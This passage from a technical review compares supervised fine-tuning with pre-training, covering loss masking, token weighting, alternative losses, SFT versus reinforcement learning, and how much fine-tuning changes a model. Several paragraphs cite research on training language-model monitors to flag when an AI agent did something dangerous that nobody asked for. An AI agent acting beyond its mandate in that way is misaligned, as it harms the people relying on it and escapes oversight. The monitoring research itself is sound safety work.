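where $p$ is the share stated in the documents, $C$ is the further share that a reader could deduce from them, $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of links of type $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one new text covers a link of that type. Growth is fast at first and levels off once the texts have covered everything deducible. The curve fits the measured accuracies closely, although a formula with this many adjustable parts would fit many slowly rising curves.

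Raghavendra and colleagues ran a smaller test in the usual SFT format. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff and wrote two questions about each. One is directly about the fact, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other requires a further step, such as who that artist's father is. For SFT, they used the direct question as the prompt, and the event and its answer as the response. They trained both the base model and a version already fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts this way.

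| Accuracy on questions with a further step | Base model | Model fine-tuned on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 12% | 27% |
| Next-token training on the event texts | 16% | 39% |
| SFT on direct questions and answers | 37% | 55% |
| Event given in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Accuracy on the direct questions also rose, to 65 and 81 per cent, but those were the training prompts, so the scores mostly measure memorisation. The questions in the table were new to both models, and SFT raised both models' accuracy on them by 25 points or more, so a few passes over 100 examples added facts that the models could use in another question. The base model did about as well after SFT as with the event in its prompt, so most of its remaining errors probably came from the extra step rather than from the missing fact.

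Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that earlier training on multi-step questions helps a model absorb new facts. Their figures support this only weakly, since SFT raised the two models' scores by similar amounts (25 and 28 points) and the model with the earlier training had started 15 points ahead. They also report that invented details about the events remained a major source of errors after training. They didn't test accuracy on older facts, where Gekhman and colleagues found the damage.

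### Data or stage

How a fact is presented in the training data matters more than the stage at which it is introduced. Allen-Zhu and Li's model couldn't use facts that it had seen hundreds of times in pre-training in the same wording, while Yang and colleagues added usable facts to a base model that had finished its pre-training. In the news test, training on questions and answers worked better than training on plain statements of the same events, although both used the same loss at the same late stage.

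The experiments compared here used different models and different kinds of fact. None of them tested whether a model learns the same new facts differently in pre-training and in SFT, with the same varied texts and the same learning rate. The training stage could therefore have an effect that these experiments can't separate from the effect of the data. The gain from mixing questions into pre-training may be such an effect.

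Ordinary SFT data are very poorly suited to adding facts, because a fact typically appears in one response, in one wording, and the model sees it only a handful of times. Developers could restate each fact in many ways, but that would take many tokens. At Yang and colleagues' ratio of 350 training tokens per token of source text, a set as large as Olmo 3 Instruct's 3.4 billion SFT tokens would cover fewer than 10 million source tokens, or about 2,000 articles. For most facts, pre-training is the only stage large enough to provide that much variety.

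## Does the same loss have the same effect in both stages?

SFT uses instruction data, which differs from pre-training data in amount and variety. Developers usually also mask part of the text, lower the learning rate, repeat the data more often and start from a trained model instead of random weights. Each of these changes can affect what a model learns from the same cross-entropy loss.

| | Pre-training | SFT |
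|---|---|---|
| Tokens that count in the loss | All | Usually only those in the response |
| Peak learning rate in the experiment by Akter and colleagues | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Passes over the data | One or a few | 2 for Olmo 3, 15 for LIMA |
| Starting weights | Random | Those of a trained model |

The sixtyfold drop in the learning rate is large even for SFT. Olmo 3 used a four- to sixfold drop. Hugging Face's training library defaults to a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and three passes over the data.

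The learning rate and the number of steps determine how close the model gets to the minimum of the loss, but the learning rate doesn't change where that minimum is. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA in batches of 32 examples, so 15 passes over 1,000 examples took about 470 steps, while the learning rate fell from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. They kept a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes, after roughly 160 to 310 steps. By contrast, Olmo 3's main pre-training run took about 1.5 million steps from random weights. After only a few hundred small steps, a model still depends heavily on its starting weights, which is one reason the same SFT data can have such different effects on different base models.

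### A lower loss and a better assistant

In pre-training, a lower loss on new text means that the model predicts that kind of text better, which is the aim of the stage. In SFT, the loss is a poor guide to the quality of the responses. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and quality, and chose their checkpoint by looking at responses to 50 held-out prompts. In the earlier InstructGPT work, human ratings kept improving long after the loss on held-out responses began to rise.

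A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a request has five equally good opening words, and the people who write responses use each of them equally often. One model gives each word a probability of 0.2, so its expected loss at that position is $-\ln 0.2=1.61$ nats. Another gives one of the words 0.96 and the others 0.01 each. Its expected loss is much higher:

$$-\tfrac15\left(\ln 0.96+4\ln 0.01\right)=3.69\text{ nats}$$

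Both models always begin with a good word, so a user would have no reason to prefer the first. The second is a worse model of how people write, but an assistant only has to produce one good response.

### Counting the prompt in the loss

Masking the prompt makes the SFT loss differ from the pre-training loss, but developers can leave the mask out. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested this with Llama-2-7B on seven instruction data sets. Their loss included every token of the instruction and the response, but not the chat template's markers. The table gives four of the seven results. The benchmark score is an average over 18 tests, and the win rate is against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

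| SFT data | Benchmarks, response only | Benchmarks, with instructions | Win rate, response only | Win rate, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,533 examples selected for MMLU | 47.18 | 47.84 | 4.42% | 9.78% |
| 13,533 examples selected for hard reasoning tasks | 48.28 | 49.15 | 36.20% | 44.15% |
| 9,229 examples from the Dolly collection | 45.54 | 48.00 | 21.54% | 30.77% |
| LIMA, 1,030 examples | 48.79 | 49.60 | 33.06% | 32.94% |

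The untuned model averaged 49.32 on the benchmarks, higher than after response-only training on any of the seven data sets. Including the instructions in the loss raised the average for every data set, but only the model trained on LIMA scored above the untuned model. Most of the benefit on these tests was therefore that SFT lowered scores by less.

Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. Models trained with instructions in the loss had a higher loss on their training data but a lower one on new instruction data, and their outputs resembled the training examples less. Penalizing models for moving away from the original model did not work as a substitute, because it made them worse at following instructions.

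The method helped most when instructions were long and responses short. If responses are only a few tokens long, a response-only mask leaves very little text to learn from, and the model can soon memorise it. Shi and colleagues also report larger gains with fewer examples, but the instructions in that comparison were always ten times as long as the responses. The method didn't improve the win rate at all on LIMA, a very small set with long responses, so length seems to matter more than the number of examples.

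#### Weights between 0 and 1

A developer can also give the prompt a partial weight. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, used one weight for prompt tokens, $\lambda_p$, and another for response tokens, $\lambda_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1N\left(\lambda_p\sum_{t\in\text{prompt}}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\lambda_r\sum_{t\in\text{response}}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

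Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Ordinary SFT has $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$. The experiments covered every pair of weights from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 except zero for both, which makes 35 settings. Repeating these settings for five base models and three data sets produced 525 models, each tested on five benchmarks.

They recommend a low to moderate weight for the prompt and a moderate to high one for the response. The ordinary setting did not have the best benchmark average for any of the 15 pairs of model and data set. This is weak evidence against it, because if all 35 settings were equally good, any one of them would have a 65 per cent chance of never coming first in 15 comparisons.

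The more detailed counts from Chatterjee and colleagues actually support masking the prompt. When they looked at each benchmark separately, a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 cases and a weight of zero was best in the other 32, or 43 per cent. Chance alone would give a weight of zero about 14 per cent, because only 5 of the 35 settings use it. A full weight on the response was best in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

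The best setting beat ordinary SFT by a relative 6.55 per cent on average, though the gain was below 5 per cent for 9 of the 15 pairs. The average is too high because the best of 35 settings was chosen using the same benchmarks that measured the gain. A fairer figure comes from a later training stage, in which the models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Models that entered this stage with the previously chosen weights finished 2.44 per cent ahead.

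#### What happens to the probabilities

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how SFT changed the average log probability of prompts and responses from the training data in three models. Response-only training barely changed the response probabilities in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, though it did change them in Mistral-7B. The prompt probabilities fell.

SFT barely changes the average loss it optimises, but that average can hide large changes at a few positions. Lin and colleagues found that only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens shifted between base and tuned models. If SFT lowers the loss by 1 nat on 5 per cent of tokens and doesn't change the rest, the average falls by only 0.05 nats, yet those tokens may determine whether the model answers the question. This fits the selection view well, at least for general instruction data.

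The fall for prompts is easier to explain, because the same weights predict both the prompt and the response, and the masked loss doesn't penalize worse predictions of the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this fall makes models worse at understanding instructions. But a model doesn't need to predict a question to answer it, and their data don't show that the lower probabilities hurt performance.

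More surprisingly, training on the prompts alone often improved models too. With a large and varied data set, it raised scores above the base model's on four of the five benchmarks, all except the one that compares open-ended responses. With the two smaller sets, the improvement was mostly in following instructions with checkable requirements. These models weren't trained to predict the responses, so they can't have learned the behaviour by imitating them. However, some prompts in such collections contain worked examples, which would teach the model something about answering.

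### When long responses drown out short ones

Even when two response tokens have the same weight, two responses may not. Training software usually averages the loss over all unmasked tokens in a batch. If example $i$ has $n_i$ of these tokens and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on one of them, the loss for the batch is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A response of 4,000 tokens therefore counts as much as 4,000 one-word answers.

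Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3 models to read records of an AI agent's work and answer with one token whether the agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had asked for. The researchers had 3,000 of these examples and wanted to train on them together with 200,000 ordinary instruction examples, whose responses averaged 4,000 tokens.

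The judgements made up 1.5 per cent of the examples but only 3,000 of about 800 million response tokens. A shuffled batch of 64 examples would typically contain one judgement, a single token among roughly 250,000 tokens of other responses. Shuffling the data sets together diluted the effect of the classification training.

Martin and Roger found two ways around this. They could multiply the loss on the judgements by a larger weight, or keep the ordinary loss and train on all the judgements first, then on the instruction data. Training in this order worked about as well as classification training alone at all three model sizes they tried, even though the second stage had many more tokens.

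The order of the data therefore had part of the effect of a weight. Averaging within each response before averaging over the batch would also weight every example equally, but then each token of a long solution would count for very little. Long documents also outweigh short ones in pre-training, but there the aim is to predict all of the text. The imbalance matters more in SFT, where a one-word answer can be all that an example is meant to teach. When a dataset mixes chat answers with long reasoning traces, the traces can easily make up most of the loss even if they are a minority of the examples.

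### Losses that trust the base model

If SFT starts from a model that already predicts many of the right tokens, cross-entropy may not be the best loss for it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared it with other losses that depend only on $p$, the probability of the target token. Their main family is

$$f_a(p)=\frac{1-p^a}{a}$$

For small $a$, $p^a=e^{a\ln p}$ is approximately $1+a\ln p$, so $f_a(p)$ approaches $-\ln p$ as $a$ goes to 0. Cross-entropy is thus one end of the family. At $a=1$ the loss is $1-p$.

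The gradient on the target's score follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $f_a$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{a-1}$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives a gradient of size

$$p^a(1-p)$$

| Probability of the target token | Cross-entropy ($a=0$) | $1-p$ loss ($a=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
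| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Under cross-entropy, the least likely tokens get the strongest push. With $a=1$, the push is strongest at a probability of 0.5 and almost disappears for very unlikely tokens. For larger $a$, the peak moves to $a/(a+1)$, so at $a=10$ the model learns mainly from tokens it already gives a probability of about 0.9.

An SFT response may contain a very unlikely token because the token is a mistake, because it is one of many acceptable wordings, or because the model has yet to learn it. Both losses depend only on the token's probability, so neither distinguishes between these cases. In all three, cross-entropy gives the token a large gradient, while the $1-p$ loss gives it a small one.

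#### Where each loss wins

Li and colleagues expected the better choice to depend on how much the base model has already learned about a task. As a rough measure, they used the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of the training responses before fine-tuning. For mathematics, this was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 with Llama-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles that require reading words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

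| Task and base model | Before SFT | Cross-entropy | $1-p$ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91% | 6.49% | 10.56% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97% | 17.00% | 32.75% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23% | 22.67% | 36.51% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.89% | 47.23% | 45.89% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.59% | 35.13% | 35.02% |
| Drawn words, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00% | 35.20% | 0.00% |

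The $1-p$ loss was far better than cross-entropy in mathematics, about equal in medicine and useless on the puzzles. We should expect it to teach little on the puzzles, because the gradient for a token with probability 0.01 is only a hundredth of what it would be under cross-entropy. But it also made the model worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for how closely its output resembled the right word fell from 44.92 to 10.15, while cross-entropy raised it to 82.48. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the $1-p$ loss reinforcing tokens that already had high probability, which on these puzzles were the wrong ones.

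In mathematics, the least likely tokens caused most of cross-entropy's disadvantage. When Li and colleagues kept cross-entropy but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16 per cent, slightly more than with the $1-p$ loss. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on only the most probable 10 per cent of tokens did better than training on all of them.

The pattern held in other areas. The $1-p$ loss also worked better on programming, and cross-entropy worked better on instruction data in languages with little training text. On general instruction data, cross-entropy worked better with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the $1-p$ loss worked better with a 14-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that the best loss switches as the base model improves, but their argument covers only the start of training in a simplified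 setting.

Poor training data could explain part of the result in mathematics. The examples came from NuminaMath, which had made Ye and colleagues' starting model much worse. A loss that gives little weight to surprising tokens protects a good model from bad examples. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* reports results for the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model on two data sets. On NuminaMath, a probability-weighted loss with the same gradient as $1-p$ beat cross-entropy by 37.33 to 23.88 per cent. On verified solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, cross-entropy scored higher, by 40.55 to 32.20 per cent. Two smaller models still did better with the probability-weighted loss on the second data set, so a developer choosing a loss would have to consider the model as well as the data.

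#### Why pre-training needs cross-entropy

The $1-p$ loss would be a bad choice for pre-training even if the gradients were large enough. Return to the question about France, with "Paris" as the next token in 27 per cent of cases and "The" in 20 per cent. The expected loss is

$$1-0.27\,p_{\text{Paris}}-0.20\,p_{\text{The}}-\dots$$

A loss that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common continuation would, with perfect training, produce a model that always gives that continuation, such as "Paris", and never produces the other kinds of document. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so it can produce a model of the whole range of text. In SFT, developers often want the model to settle on one good response, and then losing that range matters less.

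#### Reweighting and target distributions

*Dynamic Fine-Tuning*, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced, arrives at nearly the same loss from reinforcement learning. Let $y^*$ be the response in the SFT data. The gradient that raises its log probability can be written as an average over responses $y$ that the model itself generates:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

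This has the form of a reinforcement learning gradient, with the fraction as the reward. The reward is one divided by the response's probability if the model produces exactly the response in the data, and zero otherwise. A response with probability 0.01 gets a reward of 100, and one with probability 0.0001 gets 10,000. Dynamic Fine-Tuning cancels the division by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability, which it treats as a constant. The gradient then has size $p(1-p)$, the same as for the $1-p$ loss.

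The change takes one line of code, and Hugging Face's library offers it as an option. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports gains for Qwen2.5-Math models several times larger than those from ordinary SFT, but these gains also come from NuminaMath data.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* describes all such losses by the probabilities they push the model towards. The target for a token is its current probability minus the gradient on its score. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.27, the target under cross-entropy is $0.27+0.73=1$. Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, it is $0.27+0.197$, or about 0.47. Its target rises as the model becomes more confident in the token, and is only about 0.02 when the current probability is 0.01.

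Dynamic Fine-Tuning favours selecting what a model already knows over teaching it something new. In the earlier example, a model that had the fact about Paris gave the answer a probability of 0.27, while one that lacked it gave 0.003. Cross-entropy pushes both answers up with similar force (0.73 and 0.997), but Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes the first about 66 times as hard as the second (0.197 against 0.003). A run that uses it would therefore provide little evidence about whether ordinary SFT can teach.

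As a remedy, *A Unifying Lens* proposes a training target that relies more on a mixture of the model's own probabilities and a teacher's as the observed token becomes less probable. The teacher is usually an instruction-tuned version of the same model. This method had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and data, but some margins were tiny, such as 31.41 against 31.23 per cent, and the teacher provides information that ordinary SFT doesn't have.

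### Imitating text that the model did not write

In both stages, the model learns from text it did not generate. This causes little difficulty in pre-training, where the aim is to predict such text. But a deployed assistant has to continue its own responses, including any mistakes in them, and SFT examples may include few responses that continue after such mistakes. In *online* reinforcement learning, the model generates responses during training and learns from their rewards, so it trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue.

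*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules or images change between training and testing. The tasks include GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and navigation in a realistic visual environment. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the new rules, while SFT models seemed to have memorised the old ones. Reinforcement learning also carried over better to new images, partly because it improved the models' visual recognition. However, it was applied after SFT and depended on it, because SFT stabilised the format of the output. The result therefore supports using both methods rather than replacing SFT with reinforcement learning.

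*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes a related claim, that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of old abilities than SFT. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model can solve a problem in three ways, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.0001, and the rest of its attempts fail. If an SFT example shows the third solution and the model learns to write only that one, it moves $-\ln 0.0001=9.2$ nats from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old.

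Reinforcement learning rewards any correct solution, and the model will mostly find the first two. If it stops producing failed attempts and keeps the correct solutions in their old proportions, it moves only $-\ln 0.1201=2.1$ nats. Even if it always writes the most common solution, it moves only 2.3 nats. All three trained models solve the problem every time, but the SFT model moved about four times as far as either RL model. If larger changes affect other tasks more, SFT should cause more forgetting.

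Staying close to the original model is a disadvantage when that model can't produce a correct solution, because reinforcement learning then has nothing to reward. SFT could still teach it the solution in the data, as Yue and colleagues' results for a distilled model suggest.

Later work has questioned whether SFT itself causes the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that the gap exists in models that handle images and text, but looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering that data. It also notes that, in relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's outputs can beat reinforcement learning on reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect the loss rather than imitation itself. A comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning changes who writes the responses, how much weight unlikely tokens get and whether the model learns from failures,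 so it can't show which of these matters.

One way to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data is to use ordinary cross-entropy on responses that the model wrote itself. Martin and Roger did this in their second stage for a different reason. They replaced the original responses, which came from various GPT models, with responses from the Qwen3 model they were training, so that it would not also learn a new style. The model's ability to judge transcripts survived 800 million tokens of this training. That is some evidence that cross-entropy does little damage when the model wrote the responses, but they did not run the same test with the GPT responses, which might have done no more harm.

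## How much does fine-tuning change in the model?

If SFT mostly selects behaviour that the base model already has, it should need to add very little. Researchers have tried to measure the change by counting bits, comparing weights and examining the network's internal activity. But a small change can still add something new. A seven-digit telephone number contains only about 23 bits, yet SFT can't select it if the base model has never seen it.

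### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replace the vague terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" with the length of a computer program. A task $T$ is a distribution of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, with a rule for scoring the outputs. Its *task complexity* at a score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches at least that score on average:

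$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

This program has no outside help. To solve 90 per cent of school mathematics problems, it would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so it is presumably very long. A second quantity gives the program access to a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

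The information a pre-trained model contains about a task can be measured by how much shorter the shortest program for the task becomes when it can use the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python programs of several kinds and counted the script and the data stored with it, leaving out the model and the software libraries:

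- A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and puts it in front of each question.
- A data program stores compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- An adapter program stores an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that someone has already trained and that the program adds to the unchanged model.

The compression uses the model's own predictions, so a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. "Paris" takes 1.9 bits at a probability of 0.27 and 8.4 bits at 0.003. The compressed length of a text is therefore its total cross-entropy loss, in bits instead of nats. A data program decodes one batch, takes a gradient step on it and decodes the next with the updated model, so its length is roughly the sum of each batch's loss when it first appears.

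### A few hundred bytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured these lengths for SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Most of their experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pre-training, before mid-training, so the models were less likely to have already learned from curated instruction data what SFT would teach them.

On GSM8K, the untuned models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 72.2 per cent. At the shortest lengths, prompt programs mostly gave the best results. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt program, its Python script takes up 3,704 bits and its prompt about 650, or 80 bytes. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

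School mathematics can't fit into 545 bytes, let alone 80, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights, even though the model rarely showed it when given only a question.

Olmo 3 32B needed 275 times as many bits to gain another 6 points, reaching 78.4 per cent with 1.2 million bits, about the size of one small photograph. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with checkable rules such as "do not use commas", the three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. Data programs worked best at medium lengths and adapter programs at the longest.

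Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different points in training. When Olmo 3 7B had random weights, their best programs scored 1.1 per cent on GSM8K and 26.6 per cent on IFEval. Pre-training raised these scores to 67.6 and 68.5 per cent, but the programs needed about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. The researchers conclude that pre-training makes strong performance accessible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

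SmolLM3 complicates that conclusion, because post-training also raised its best score, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on IFEval. Post-training may have taught the model something, or the programs that started from the pre-trained model may have missed some of what it could already do. Mid-training may also have contributed, if the pre-trained checkpoint predates it.

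Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that post-training for both model families included training data for both tests, so the fall in program length may partly reflect training on the test task. The later stages of Olmo 3 also included reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate SFT.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this definition to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who took the steady rise in accuracy with more examples as evidence that fine-tuning teaches skills. The reply is that the hypothesis never required a few examples to bring a model to its best possible score. A short program can reach a high score even if the last few points take far more information. Olmo 3 32B may be such a case, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest programs did not score substantially above 78.4 per cent.

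The reply removes the contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program or how high a score has to be, so they report the whole curve of length against score. Two readers can accept the same curve and still disagree about whether 5 million bits is superficial or substantial.

The measured lengths are also only upper bounds, and some are far too high. Before post-training, SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score with a program of $5\times10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably stored a full copy of the fine-tuned model. According to the paper, the training set for this task compresses to about $3\times10^7$ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training run should get the same score with less than a thousandth of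 the bits.

The complexity of a task without a model is even harder to estimate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure it, so they can't measure how much information a model contains about a task. They assume that school mathematics is complex without a model, which is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it.

Another objection is that the definition measures length in bits and ignores computation. A few kilobytes of code can hold the rules of chess and an exhaustive search through all possible games. This program would play perfectly if it could run to completion, so chess has a low task complexity even without a model. By this measure, a network that had learned to play very well would contain almost no information about chess.

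The same problem arises for language models, because a short program could make a model write mathematics problems, attempt them, check the answers with ordinary code and train on the successes for a year. If this worked, the model would gain a skill it had never had from a program only a few thousand bits long. This objection is weak against the 545-byte result if that program only added a prompt, because the model then had no chance to practise. It is more serious for reinforcement learning, where the code for the reward can be very short and the training very long.

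### One bit per weight

Another approach is to compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, tested how coarsely they could store the difference. For each weight matrix, they kept only the sign of every change and multiplied all the signs by one number, the average size of the changes:

$$\hat\Delta=\alpha\,\text{sign}(W_{\text{fine}}-W_{\text{base}}),\qquad \alpha=\text{mean}\,|W_{\text{fine}}-W_{\text{base}}|$$

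Suppose fine-tuning changes four weights by 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.002. The average size of these changes is 0.002, so they are stored as 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. The researchers then adjusted this shared size, $\alpha$, for each matrix so that the compressed model's logits matched those of the fine-tuned model on 800 short passages of web text.

| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
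|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.57 | 38.96 | – |
| Chat model | 22.74 | 45.32 | 6.56 |
| Signs and average size only | 18.27 | 41.10 | 6.31 |
| Signs and adjusted size | 20.24 | 44.95 | 6.47 |
| Low-rank approximation (rank 128), adjusted | 11.83 | 43.32 | 5.85 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The last row shows a different kind of compression, which stores each change as the product of two thin matrices. The compressed model did worse than the base model on mathematics, so the useful part of the change doesn't fit into a few directions. The one-bit method worked about as well on most of the other fine-tuned models Liu and colleagues tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends the method to several bits per weight and also reports that small errors in $\alpha$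 can quickly make the model worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that much of the information in the weight change may be redundant. One bit per weight is still about 7 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,400 times the length of the program that took Olmo 3 7B to its best GSM8K score. For SmolLM3, it would be 3 billion bits, compared with 30 million for the largest training set used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. A training run computes the weight change from the base model, the data and a short piece of code, so the change can't contain more information than the data and code do. One bit per weight therefore overstates how much SFT adds. (Their text says "understate", but their comparison only makes sense the other way round.)

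A compressible change can still be useful. Llama 2 7B's chat model scored 9.2 points higher than the base model on GSM8K, and the one-bit version kept 6.7 of those points. This shows that the exact size of each weight's change matters little, which is compatible with either selection or teaching.

### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by location in the network. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector $h$, and the last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. The researchers froze the earlier layers of a base model and trained only an addition to $W$ to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. They count whatever the base model can imitate this way as superficial.

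Each cell in the table gives the scores of the base model, the base model with a retrained output layer, and the aligned model, in that order.

| Model | GSM8K | Truthful and informative answers | Responses rated most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 → 14.0 → 23.0% | 34 → 66 → 68% | 66 → 0 → 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 → 22.6 → 32.4% | 23 → 55 → 71% | 80 → 0 → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 → 27.7 → 44.0% | 33 → 64 → 75% | 92 → 12 → 6% |
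| Qwen 3B | 63.8 → 67.0 → 72.3% | 40 → 65 → 74% | 29 → 0 → 0% |

Retraining the output layer was enough to make the models almost as safe as the aligned versions, and it eliminated toxic output on a separate test. In mathematics, however, it recovered only 25 to 62 per cent of the gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial but also involves a deeper ability to reason and use context.

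In one of their examples, a problem about the price of pastries, the base model added up the three unit prices and ignored the quantities. With a retrained output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out each item correctly, but gave the sum of 204, 160 and 330 as 894. The aligned model got the right answer, 694. The retrained layer had copied the step-by-step style, which led the model to multiply correctly but did not prevent the addition error.

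The size of the mathematics gain depends on how researchers test the base model. Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.7 per cent for the Llama-2-7B base model, while Liu and colleagues report 13.57 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark. Their scores for the chat version are close, at 23.0 and 22.74 per cent. The gain that Chen and colleagues set out to explain is therefore only about half as large in Liu and colleagues' tests. The aligned Llama models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so even the remaining gain isn't necessarily due to SFT.

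Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a superficial change need not be at the output layer. When they retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their other programs. They were long because $W$ has about 410 million entries, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of a few hundred bits is much smaller, yet it affects the activity in every layer. The same improvement can therefore be superficial under one definition but not the other, since one depends on where the change is and the other on how much information it takes to describe.

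A second experiment is better evidence for the selection view. Chen and colleagues trained a correction using Llama-2-7B and its chat version, then applied it to Llama-2-13B. The correction takes the base model's highest logits as input and moves its predictions towards those of the aligned model. It raised the larger model's mathematics score from 6.6 to 16.8 per cent and cut its share of most harmful responses from 80 per cent to zero. The same correction raised Llama-2-7B's mathematics score only from 3.7 to 11.1 per cent. We would expect the larger model to gain more if the correction supplied a way of answering while the mathematical ability came from the model itself.

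### Where the network changes

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base models layer by layer with versions that had been through SFT but no reinforcement learning. The models were OLMo 2, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B.

One study measured how similarly models represent the same texts before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between texts. In the largest model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 in the last one. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights in the final layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

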